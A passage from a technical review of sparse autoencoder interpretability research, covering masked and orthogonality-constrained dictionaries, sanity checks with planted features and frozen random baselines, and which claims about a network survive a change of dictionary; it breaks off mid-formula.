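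At d = 50, the clustered mask reconstructs slightly better than the random mask, but its novelty is nine points higher. Worse reconstruction can't explain the higher novelty, so the arrangement of the coordinates probably has some effect of its own. This may be the experiment's best evidence that a mask's structure changes the latents, although it also comes from a single seed.

### Support diversity

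A latent's support is the set of coordinates it may use. With a random mask, almost every latent has its own support. The clustered mask keeps d, n and k the same but makes many latents share a support. It has 73 possible supports at d = 7, 10 at d = 50 and 2 at d = 200, where about 2,048 latents share each one. In models of the cerebellum, cells with many inputs in common carried redundant information, so latents in the clustered dictionaries might also be redundant.

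At d = 200, about 6.2% of the clustered latents never fired, compared with 0.7% of the randomly masked ones. Mendoza-Smith calls this a hundredfold increase, but it is about ninefold. The clustered masks also had a higher relative error, at 0.518 compared with 0.415. At the two smaller values of d, they reconstructed slightly better than the random masks, although at d = 50 they still had more latents that never fired.

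Incomplete coverage also raises the error at d = 200. Two blocks of 200 coordinates cover only 400 of the 512, so no latent can use the remaining 112, and the dictionary can only reproduce their average. If the activation's variance were spread evenly across coordinates, this alone would explain the higher error. A fairer test would use block sizes that divide 512 exactly, such as 8, 64 and 256. Support diversity may well keep latents in use, but this experiment is weak evidence that it improves reconstruction.

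### Whether the novel latents make sense

A novel latent might be a concept that ordinary SAEs miss, or just noise. Mendoza-Smith had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, rate 25 latents from each of three dictionaries. For each latent, the models received the 15 passages on which it fired most strongly, but not the name of its dictionary. They rated how clearly the passages shared a theme, from 1 to 5, and tried to name the theme.

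| Dictionary | Mean coherence | 95% interval | Latents with a named concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 3.59 | 3.21–3.96 | 100% |
| Random mask, d = 200 | 3.72 | 3.34–4.06 | 96% |
| Random mask, d = 7 | 2.83 | 2.43–3.27 | 84% |

So the only mask with more novelty than a new seed, the strictest one, also has less coherent latents. Many still make some sense, since the judges named a concept for 84% of them. The scores for d = 200 and the ordinary SAE are too close to tell apart, but with only 25 latents each, the test would probably miss a difference smaller than about half a point.

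The judges rated a sample of all latents, not just the novel ones. At d = 7 this matters little, because more than four in five latents are novel. At d = 200, a third or more of the sample probably had some match in the reference, so the good score there is weaker evidence about novel latents. The judges also saw only the passages where a latent fires most strongly, and it may be much less coherent elsewhere.

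Examples from a dictionary with d = 30 show that the novel latents are mixed. One fires on "doesn", "isn" and "don", the first parts of negative contractions. Another seems to fire on the word after "of", and a third fires on unrelated tokens with no theme that Mendoza-Smith could identify. One of the latents with a close match is for the ends of sentences, and it has an overlap of 0.96 with an ordinary latent.

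The contraction latent has a best overlap of only 0.08, but an ordinary SAE might still cover contractions with separate latents for "don't", "doesn't" and "isn't", each overlapping slightly with the broader one. The two dictionaries would then divide the same subject matter differently. One could test this by checking whether a few ordinary latents together predict when the contraction latent fires.

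Novel latents were also rarer. At d = 7, the median novel latent fired on 0.82% of tokens, compared with 2.51% for latents with an overlap above 0.5. Rare latents are less stable across seeds in ordinary SAEs too, so some of the novel ones might not reappear under a new seed even with the same mask.

Very few latents had a good match at any mask size. Only 22 of the 4,096 had an overlap above 0.5 at d = 7, and only 57 did at d = 200. Mendoza-Smith does not give this count for two ordinary SAEs, so it's unclear whether the mask or the short training is responsible.

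### Do the coordinates mean anything?

A random mask is an arbitrary restriction only if the individual coordinates of the activation have no meaning. If they are meaningful, restricting features to a few of them might suit the network, and the mask would be partly an informed prior.

The best evidence is from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They compared the coordinates of each of 12 language models with a target, such as the coordinates of another model. For each target coordinate, they found the single most correlated coordinate in the tested model, then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated the test after randomly rotating the tested model's activations. A rotation preserves all distances and angles between activations, so it should make no difference if the coordinates are arbitrary.

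Rotating the coordinates lowered the correlation between every pair of models, but the average fell only from 0.27 to 0.25. The same pattern held for brain recordings from people reading sentences and for linguistic properties such as grammatical correctness. But a rotation chosen to maximise the correlation did much better than the original coordinates. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the coordinates "partially canonical".

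They also trained linear regressions to predict linguistic properties from the activations. In every model, the regression weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates than after a random rotation. This finding is the most relevant to masks because a latent limited to a few coordinates can better represent a property that is concentrated on a few, although a random mask would still have to include those coordinates.

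The effect develops mostly during training. In five sizes of Pythia, including the 70M model that Mendoza-Smith used, the average advantage of the original coordinates rose from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end. One possible cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm. It scales each weight's update separately, which gives the original coordinates a special role even if the network's structure does not.

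Adam also seems to produce outlier coordinates, which take far larger values than the rest. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), a version of Adam that does its scaling in rotated coordinates almost eliminated them. *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that removing outliers in this way does not hurt performance, so a network can have outliers it doesn't need. Outliers can still carry information, since their size is closely related to how often a token appears in the training data, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

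Outliers could affect a masked dictionary more than an ordinary one. Mendoza-Smith trained on raw activations, so errors on large coordinates dominate the loss. At d = 7, only about 56 latents can write to any given coordinate. If layer 3 of Pythia-70M has a strong outlier, training would push those 56 latents to reproduce it, and the random mask would determine which latents those are. Mendoza-Smith kept every token, whereas De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence because its activation was often orders of magnitude larger than the others and inflated their results.

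To settle whether the choice of coordinates matters for Expander SAEs, one could apply a fixed random rotation to all the activations, train masked dictionaries on the result, and compare them with ones trained on the original coordinates. The two would probably perform about equally well, given how small de Varda and colleagues' effect is. That would mean a random mask on the residual stream is close to an arbitrary constraint, as it appears to be.

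### Constraints on the angles between latents

Mendoza-Smith describes Expander SAEs as the first to test a fixed limit on the coordinates each latent uses, so there is no second masked dictionary to compare them with. The closest comparison is *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025), which instead trains a BatchTopK SAE with an added penalty on latents that point in similar directions. Training reshuffles the latents into groups at every step, and the penalty for each latent is the square of its highest cosine similarity with another latent in its group.

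The penalty discourages combined latents. Suppose "red" and "square" are perpendicular directions and a third latent represents "red square", halfway between them. Each of the three has a cosine of 0.71 with at least one other, so each gets a penalty of 0.5. Without the combined latent, the penalty is zero.

On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, 9% of OrtSAE's latents had no cosine of 0.2 or more with any BatchTopK latent. The corresponding figure for BatchTopK was 1.5%. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction's highest cosine with 65,536 others would be only about 0.09, so 0.2 is a lenient threshold for a match, and the 9% that miss it are far from every latent in the BatchTopK dictionary. Most of OrtSAE's latents have at least a weak match there.

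Poor fit is a much less likely explanation here than for the masked dictionaries. At a later layer of the same model, OrtSAE explained 83.6% of the variance and BatchTopK 84.3%. Their interpretability scores were similar at the layer where Korznikov and colleagues counted the unique latents. In one example, a BatchTopK latent for the word "Queen" was close to a weighted sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for the same word and one for royal titles in general. The BatchTopK latent had absorbed the concept of royal titles, which OrtSAE represented with a separate latent.

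But the 1.5% appears to be the share of BatchTopK latents with no relative in OrtSAE, rather than a comparison between two BatchTopK runs, so the study has no seed baseline. The penalty might also produce isolated latents whether or not they are useful. Lim and colleagues found that isolated latents recur less often across seeds than latents with close neighbours, and OrtSAE is designed to remove close neighbours. Training it with several seeds would show whether the same 9% recur. The same test could be run on the dictionary in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), which penalises the overlap between every pair of latents.

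Counting matched latents would be the wrong test for some constrained designs. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups latents into blocks that switch on and off together, so that a single block can hold a multidimensional feature, such as the circle of weekdays. Rotating the directions within a block, and adjusting the encoder to match, changes neither the reconstruction nor which blocks are active. Two runs could therefore learn blocks that span the same subspaces without sharing a single direction, so a fair comparison has to match subspaces instead of individual latents.

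## Can current measures tell a discovered feature from an imposed one?

A latent that appears under one prior but not another may be a real feature that the other dictionary missed, or it may be a by-product of the prior. The usual measures are poor at telling the two apart. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, the group behind OrtSAE, trained SAEs on data with known features. Most designs missed over 90% of the features despite explaining about 70% of the variance. When the researchers fixed parts of SAEs at random values, scores for interpretability, probing and editing often fell only slightly.

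### Planted features

The planted data have 100 dimensions and 3,200 true features, each a random direction. Every sample is a sum of about 20 of them, with strengths that vary around 1. Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so every dictionary matched the data in size and sparsity. For each true feature, they then found the closest latent.

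When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, yet still explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. Matryoshka found slightly more features of medium frequency, but missed some of the most common.

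This is strong evidence that a prior can determine what a dictionary finds. TopK applies the limit of 20 active features to each sample, while BatchTopK applies it to the average over a batch. When all features were equally common, TopK found nearly all of them and BatchTopK found almost none. TopK did better even though its prior was less accurate, since the true number of active features varies between samples, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and only BatchTopK allows for this. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the strict limit leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. If so, choosing a design to match the data, as Hindupur and colleagues recommend, is not always best.

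### What depends on the synthetic data

An explained variance of 67% is not actually good for these data. Take 3,200 random directions that are unrelated to the true features. The best of them typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with a given activation, so subtracting its contribution removes about 12% of the squared length. Doing this 20 times leaves

(1 − 0.34²)²⁰ ≈ 0.09.

A random dictionary with a slow, greedy encoder could therefore explain about 91% of the variance. With so many directions in so few dimensions, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the directions are right.

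The problem is also unusually hard. By the compressed-sensing rule, recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes more than about a constant times 20 · ln(3,200/20) ≈ 101 dimensions, and the data have only 100. Gemma-2-2B would have much more room for the earlier example of a million features with 100 active.

The recovery rates for unequal frequencies also give the rarest feature the same weight as the most common one. Given the distribution of frequencies, the most common 43% of features account for nearly 99% of all firings, and the most common 8% for about 55%. If TopK found mainly the most common features, it missed very few of the firings in a typical sample. The other designs missed a lot, whether we count features or firings.

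The features in this test occur independently, unlike features in language. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides more realistic data with 16,384 planted features. About two thirds of these form trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their four designs on these data with k = 20, the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31–0.44 for the others. TopK's advantage therefore does not depend on the features being independent.

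This result may depend on the training settings. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, on the same data with the benchmark's recommended settings. After one-to-one matching, their average cosines with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Each average covers only as many features as the SAE has latents, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but none of these designs failed as badly as in the test with 100 dimensions.

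### Three partly random dictionaries

For real language models, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines that training can change only in part:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
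- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

If a measure reliably detects learned features, ordinary SAEs should clearly beat all three on it. The team trained them on two layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with 131,072 latents. The table shows BatchTopK results for the earlier Gemma layer with about 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds.

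| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from the best one or five latents. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

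The paper's headline comparisons come from different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.79 on reconstruction, against 0.85 for the trained SAE, and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72. The fully frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72. For interpretability, the abstract gives 0.87 against 0.90 without naming the baseline, while the main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every measure, because the soft-frozen decoder is worse at probing than the fully frozen one, which is much worse at reconstruction and editing.

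"Match" is therefore too strong a word for the overall result. Across the three layers, trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds per design, the other comparisons may have been too noisy to show a real difference.

Editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of about 0.5. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen decoder for Llama-3-8B explained no variance and probed at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing, while the trained SAE scored only 0.527. Scores on the later Gemma layer were similarly low for every dictionary, so we can learn little from the editing test about either that layer or the Llama layer. On the earlier Gemma layer,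 where editing did work, the frozen decoder in the table exceeded 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE did.

### How random a soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder is the only baseline that fully matches trained SAEs on editing, so it matters how much it can learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any latent can reach a given feature's direction is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. They conclude that the decoder cannot learn meaningful directions and must be combining nearly random ones efficiently.

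But a latent can get fairly close to a feature without reaching it. At the limit, its direction is

0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is the random start and u is any perpendicular direction of length one. If u points along a feature, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, far above the 0.02 or so typical of random directions. Several latents can do better together. If ten latents have different random starts but the same u, and all fire equally strongly, the random parts partly cancel and the sum has a cosine of about 0.92 with the feature.

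Under a stricter limit, each latent must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, so its cosine with a typical feature can reach only about 0.3. The editing score still fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, while explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score dropped to about 0.56, so small learned adjustments seem to provide most of the editing ability. These results are evidence against treating a good editing score as proof that single latents have the right directions, but they don't show that random directions are sufficient.

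Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because trained SAEs seem to change little early on. After 5% of training, most decoder directions in one JumpReLU SAE were still close to their random starting values, but the explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end of training.

### What the encoder can still learn

When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. A latent could respond reliably to French text and still add a random direction to the reconstruction. Interpretability scores and probing would not detect this, because they depend only on when latents fire. The same is true of the F1 tests on planted clusters and the coherence ratings of masked dictionaries. High scores for a frozen decoder may therefore mean that the encoder has found real features.

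This reply is limited because the reconstruction loss rewards a latent for firing when its random direction helps reconstruct the input, not when a feature is present. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder mainly learns to select useful combinations from a large random dictionary, though they don't claim to have confirmed this.

The reply also does not apply to the frozen encoder, whose latents respond to random directions. This baseline did worse, with only about 30% of its latents having interpretability scores above 0.7, so learning when latents should fire does seem to matter. But its one-latent probing score was still 0.638, which keeps more than half of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, partly because some of the dictionary's 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

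Of the three baselines, the frozen encoder is the most similar to the fly's mushroom body. In both, random units (Kenyon cells in the fly) support useful decisions without each one corresponding to a feature. Unlike a Kenyon cell, however, each of the encoder's latents receives every input.

A latent can also score high on interpretability while missing at least half of the texts it should detect. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new texts similar to those on which a latent fires, and measured how often the latent fired on them. In an SAE with a million latents, 82 of 1,347 highly interpretable latents fired on half or fewer of the new texts. People rated 79% of such missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for texts on which the latent fired. This test could show whether frozen dictionaries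 produce latents for whole concepts or only for arbitrary parts of them.

### Random dictionaries in image recognition

Research on image recognition had already shown that the encoder matters. In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) trained dictionaries and encoders separately, combined them freely, and trained a classifier on the resulting codes. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on three image collections when the encoder solves the L1 sparse-coding problem for each input.

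| Dictionary | CIFAR-10 | NORB | Caltech 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 74.0% | 93.8% | 67.2% |
| Random samples of the data | 76.6% | 95.0% | 72.6% |
| Learned by sparse coding | 78.5% | 94.1% | 72.6% |

Random samples of the data, such as small patches cut from images, worked nearly as well as learned directions. Coates and Ng concluded that a dictionary mainly needs to cover the space of inputs, and that a good encoder matters more than the exact directions. But pure noise did four to five points worse than the learned dictionary on two of the three collections. Random samples contain a lot of information about the data, so their success doesn't show that arbitrary directions are good enough.

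The frozen decoder in the earlier table lies somewhere between the two, because it contains some information about the network. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions at random but gave them the same overall covariance as real activations. This raised its explained variance to 0.570, compared with 0.430 for uniformly random directions.

Network architecture can have a similar effect. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe and colleagues (2011) found that certain networks produced useful features even with random weights, and they attributed a surprisingly large share of some image-recognition methods' performance to architecture alone. These image studies measured classification accuracy from many features together, so they don't show whether any single feature is meaningful.

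### Random networks

Frozen baselines pair a random dictionary with a trained network. Heap and colleagues did the reverse, training ordinary TopK SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised the weights in several ways. One method replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights.

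For the largest model, interpretability scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, which may explain why an earlier study of one-layer models found that the scores separated random networks from trained ones. The measure was still somewhat informative, because scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh random noise. To score well, latents therefore need some regular structure in the input, but not necessarily anything the network has learned.

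Random networks can provide this structure because they carry information about the input. If a token's input vector is a sparse sum Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix R gives (RD)z, a sparse sum with the same code but different directions. In Heap and colleagues' small simulations, random networks with nonlinear layers also preserved such structure and may have strengthened it. An SAE latent for the word "dog" in a random network can therefore correctly describe the activations without being evidence of anything the network learned.

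A simple measure of how varied a latent's tokens are did separate the trained networks from the random ones. If pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, its entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ.

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract concepts. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. But the control with random noise at every token also had high entropy, so a high-entropy latent suggests learned abstraction only if it is also interpretable across the tokens it fires on.

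### Measures that do separate the cases

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the frozen-decoder test to models that turn satellite observations of each small patch of land into a vector. The trained and frozen dictionaries had 1,024 latents, about 16 of them active. For the AlphaEarth model, the trained dictionary left 2.7% of the variance unexplained and the frozen one left 22%. For Tessera, the figures were 8.4% and 47%. Reconstruction therefore clearly separated learned directions from random ones, but the planted-feature test shows that it can't establish that the learned directions are the true features.

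A measure of how specific latents are did not separate a trained Matryoshka dictionary from a frozen one. The measure checks each latent against 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland. Of the latents counted, 88% in the trained dictionary matched at most one group, compared with 89% in the frozen one. But 80% of the trained latents matched no group.

The scoring rule explains why. A latent counts as a match if it ranks a random example of the concept above a random non-example at least 65% of the time, with ties counting as half. Suppose a latent fires on a share q of the examples and never on anything else. Its score is

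q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 + q/2,

so it needs to fire on at least 30% of the examples. An average latent here fires on only 1.6% of all locations, so most latents match nothing and therefore count as specific. Benson and colleagues conclude that this apparent specificity comes from sparsity, not from what the dictionary has learned.

Some practical tasks require learned latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports tests of a method that gives more weight to rare latents, using knowledge graphs and collections of formal mathematics, among other material. A random dictionary with the same weighting and a similar average number of active latents performed worse than the learned one. The comparison is imperfect because the random dictionary spread its activity less evenly, and 11% of its latents never fired on a sample used to set its threshold.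 It also had no trained encoder, so a frozen decoder with a trained encoder might perform closer to the learned dictionary.

Standard benchmarks can still be useful for comparing trained SAEs, even if they are weak tests against random baselines. On planted data, Chanin found that probing with four latents ranked SAEs in roughly the order of their true feature recovery (rank correlation 0.76). With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their recovery varied widely. Another SAEBench test, which measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Its scores also sometimes fell as training continued.

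Agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds may be a better test. Two frozen decoders with different seeds share no more directions than expected by chance, while well-trained TopK dictionaries often share more than half of their latents. Even soft-frozen latents with the same learned part would have a cosine of only about 0.36 across seeds, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Agreement also distinguished trained networks from random ones in Gerasimov and colleagues' test on GPT-2. But shared starting directions can artificially raise agreement, so the runs need independent starts.

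## Which conclusions about a network survive a change of dictionary?

Researchers usually want to know whether a network represents a concept, lacks one, uses a feature to produce a behaviour, or reaches an answer through a particular circuit of features. Few need a reproducible list of latents for its own sake. Claims that a concept is present usually survive a change of dictionary, while claims that one is absent need other evidence. Claims that a feature produces a behaviour survive a new seed in some settings and mostly fail in others. Nobody seems to have checked whether a circuit explanation survives a change to a different kind of dictionary.

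### Claims that a network represents a concept

An SAE computes its latents from the activation alone. If a latent reliably picks out French in texts it was not trained on, the activation must contain that information, even if a second dictionary has no such latent. But the second dictionary might spread "French" over several latents, so the claim that the network has a single feature for French may not survive. A good probing score supports only the claim that the information is present, since even Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries scored well above chance.

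Comparisons of designs are consistent with this. Karvonen and colleagues found that the seven designs in SAEBench had similar probing scores, and that every SAE beat a probe limited to the same number of raw coordinates. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared eight designs on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

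On a small test, the random seed can affect a dictionary's score more than its design does. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On SAEBench's original one-latent probing test, which uses five data sets, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance in scores and the seed for 71%. On a newer version with 113 data sets, the shares were 27% and 8%. Averaging over more concepts probably reduces the effect of which latents each run happens to learn.

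Concepts about types of phrase are safer to report than concepts about fragments of words, because their latents are more likely to reappear. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2, 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones.

Broad conclusions can also survive a change of dictionary. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an SAE with 15 latents to sort the sentences of a model's reasoning into categories. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents had a match. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) varied six settings of the SAEs it used on an image classifier, including the seed, the width and the L1 penalty. The number of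 latents that correlated with image classes changed, but the results from every version suggested that later layers represent classes more sparsely and in a more distributed way.

A seed check is less strict when both runs start from the same weights. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained its SAEs with a new seed and data order. The average cosine between the two versions of a latent was 0.93, and 0.98 for the ten latents the paper highlights. But over 99.5% of latents kept the same position in the dictionary, which would be nearly impossible with independent random starts. The two runs probably shared their starting weights, so they likely agree more than independent runs would.

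Researchers can also limit their conclusions to what several runs share. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses dictionaries to find groups of related words that help explain why a model prefers one next token to another. The full groups varied between seeds, but 72–75% of the words shared by two runs also appeared in a third, compared with less than 2% for unrelated examples.

### Claims that a network lacks a concept

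A dictionary may have no latent for a concept because the dictionary is too small, its training data rarely contained the concept, or narrower latents have absorbed it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found another cause when they studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They could control the model's answer well with a dictionary built from labels for the names and their order, so the network does represent these attributes. But SAEs tended to learn only the stronger of two attributes, even when the difference in strength was small. A researcher with only the SAE might conclude that the network lacks the weaker one.

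Kantamneni and colleagues describe a latent from Gemma-2-9B that detected the phrase "living room" in English, ranking a sentence with the phrase above one without it 99% of the time. On French translations this fell to 64%, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. This doesn't show that the model fails to recognise living rooms in French. Probes trained on raw activations generally performed better under such changes than SAE probes did.

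The training data can matter in the same way. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

A probe on the raw activations is usually a better test of whether a concept is absent than a search through the dictionary's latents. For each of 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the probing method with the best validation score, first from five standard methods and then with SAE probes added. With SAE probes available, they picked one for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. A failed probe on the raw activations doesn't prove that a concept is absent, but it avoids the dictionary's loss of information.

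Training more dictionaries of the same design can find concepts that some runs miss, but not concepts that the design's prior rules out. If a design learns a concept in 30% of runs, five runs will all miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and ten runs about 3% of the time. Before claiming that a network lacks a concept, researchers therefore need to check several priors as well as several seeds, and none of these studies did.

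This difference between presence and absence supports an argument by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept that simpler methods often beat SAEs when researchers already know the concept they want to detect or control, but argue that SAEs can also help researchers find concepts nobody thought to look for, such as what makes people click on a headline. If researchers find "how-to questions" this way, they can label new headlines without the SAE and test the idea directly. They might find different ideas with another dictionary, but the test result would still hold. However, they can't tell from one dictionary how many good ideas it missed.

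### Claims that a feature causes a behaviour

Researchers usually support causal claims by removing or strengthening a latent and observing the output. In Li's tests on vision networks, the share of matched latents with nearly equal effects across seeds varied widely between settings. No pair had nearly equal effects when the second dictionary had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches between trained latents.

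Li also shows how to compare two latents without running the rest of the network. Let c be the cosine between their decoder directions, ρ the cosine between their strengths across tokens, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. The squared difference between what they add to the activations, divided by the squared size of the first latent's contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

For c = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the formula gives 0.29, which is above Li's limit of 0.25, so this pair would fail even though the directions are almost the same. A rule based on this formula wrongly predicted the effect on the output for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting, compared with up to 3.4% for a rule based on encoder and decoder directions.

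Those experiments changed only the seed. SAEBench compares designs. Matryoshka did best on five of its eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity, including the test of editing one fact without altering others. ReLU did worst on that test. Rankings depend on the measure, though. *CE-Bench* (2025), which scored six designs for interpretability but left out Matryoshka, ranked TopK and a design called p-annealing highest.

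Matryoshka's lead on five of the eight measures is less secure than it looks. Two of the five test what happens when researchers remove selected latents, and Chanin advises against using either, partly because both scores can fall as training continues. Matryoshka's advantage on one of them also disappeared on Pythia-160M. The suite has no repeated seeds. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), its 252 SAEs cover seven designs, three widths, two models and six levels of sparsity, which leaves one SAE per combination (7 × 3 × 2 × 6 = 252). The comparison also measures how well edits work on average, not whether two designs attribute the same behaviour to the same concept.

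The number of latents behind a behaviour can depend on the training data. Makelov and colleagues needed to change fewer latents to edit GPT-2's representation of a name when the SAE was trained on sentences from the task instead of general web text. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) similarly warns that design choices that may seem incidental affect how well latents can be separated.

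Effects that combine many latents may be more robust. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds connected latents in Gemma-2-2B and averages their directions to steer the model away from toxic or sycophantic answers. Two draws of example texts gave sets of connections with a Jaccard overlap of only 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. But the steering directions had average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and their effect on the answers hardly changed. Averaging hides differences between single latents, much as the fly's output neurons average over variable Kenyon cells. The dictionary stayed the same throughout, so this is only indirect evidence about what happens when it changes.

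### Claims that a circuit explains an output

A circuit is a set of features in successive layers and the connections between them that together produce an output. Researchers build circuits from SAEs, which reconstruct a single activation, or from transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. A new dictionary can split or merge the features in a circuit, which also changes the connections. No published study seems to have traced the same behaviour with both SAEs and transcoders and compared the explanations.

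The closest test changes only the seed. Li trained TopK SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M and computed how strongly each latent in the first layer affects each latent in the second. Li then tried to rebuild one seed's table of connections from another's, scoring a perfect reconstruction as 1 and an empty table as 0. Matching latents one to one scored 0.22. Writing each direction as a sparse sum of the other dictionary's directions scored 0.57, so the tables differ partly because the same connections are divided differently among the latents.

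In practice, a circuit diagram includes only the latents that are active on a given text. For these latents, the score was 0.85 when Li used every latent in the other dictionary, but 0.47 when Li used only the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the TopK cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, compared with 11% for a random 10%. Two diagrams of the same computation can therefore look different because of which latents fell just above or below the cutoff.

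Circuit methods often assume that an edit at one layer leaves the same latents active at the next, and how well this holds depends on the SAE's design. Li tested the assumption on public SAEs for the same layers of one model, using an error measure that equals 1 for a prediction of no change. The median error was 0.79 for TopK and 0.075 for ReLU. ReLU latents fade in and out gradually, whereas a TopK latent jumps from zero to a substantial strength. The ReLU SAEs also reconstructed the activations less well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

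Allowing latents to switch on and off made the TopK predictions of the latents far more accurate, but it made predictions of the model's behaviour worse. Li inserted the predicted latents into the network on a task where the model chooses the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error in the model's preference was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual method and 0.237 for predicting no change. Some of the switching in a TopK circuit therefore seems to come from the dictionary. Inside the network, the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct also changes, which offsets the excess effect of the switching.

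*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In most settings, more than half of the latents found in both runs corresponded to single neurons of the model, and wider transcoders added few new shared latents. Much of the stable part of a transcoder circuit may therefore be visible without a dictionary.

### A prior on connections

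Researchers can also build the assumption that circuits are simple into the dictionaries themselves. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes an early attempt on Pythia-70M. In simplified form, the effect of an earlier dictionary's latents on a later one's is

V = E₂W₁,

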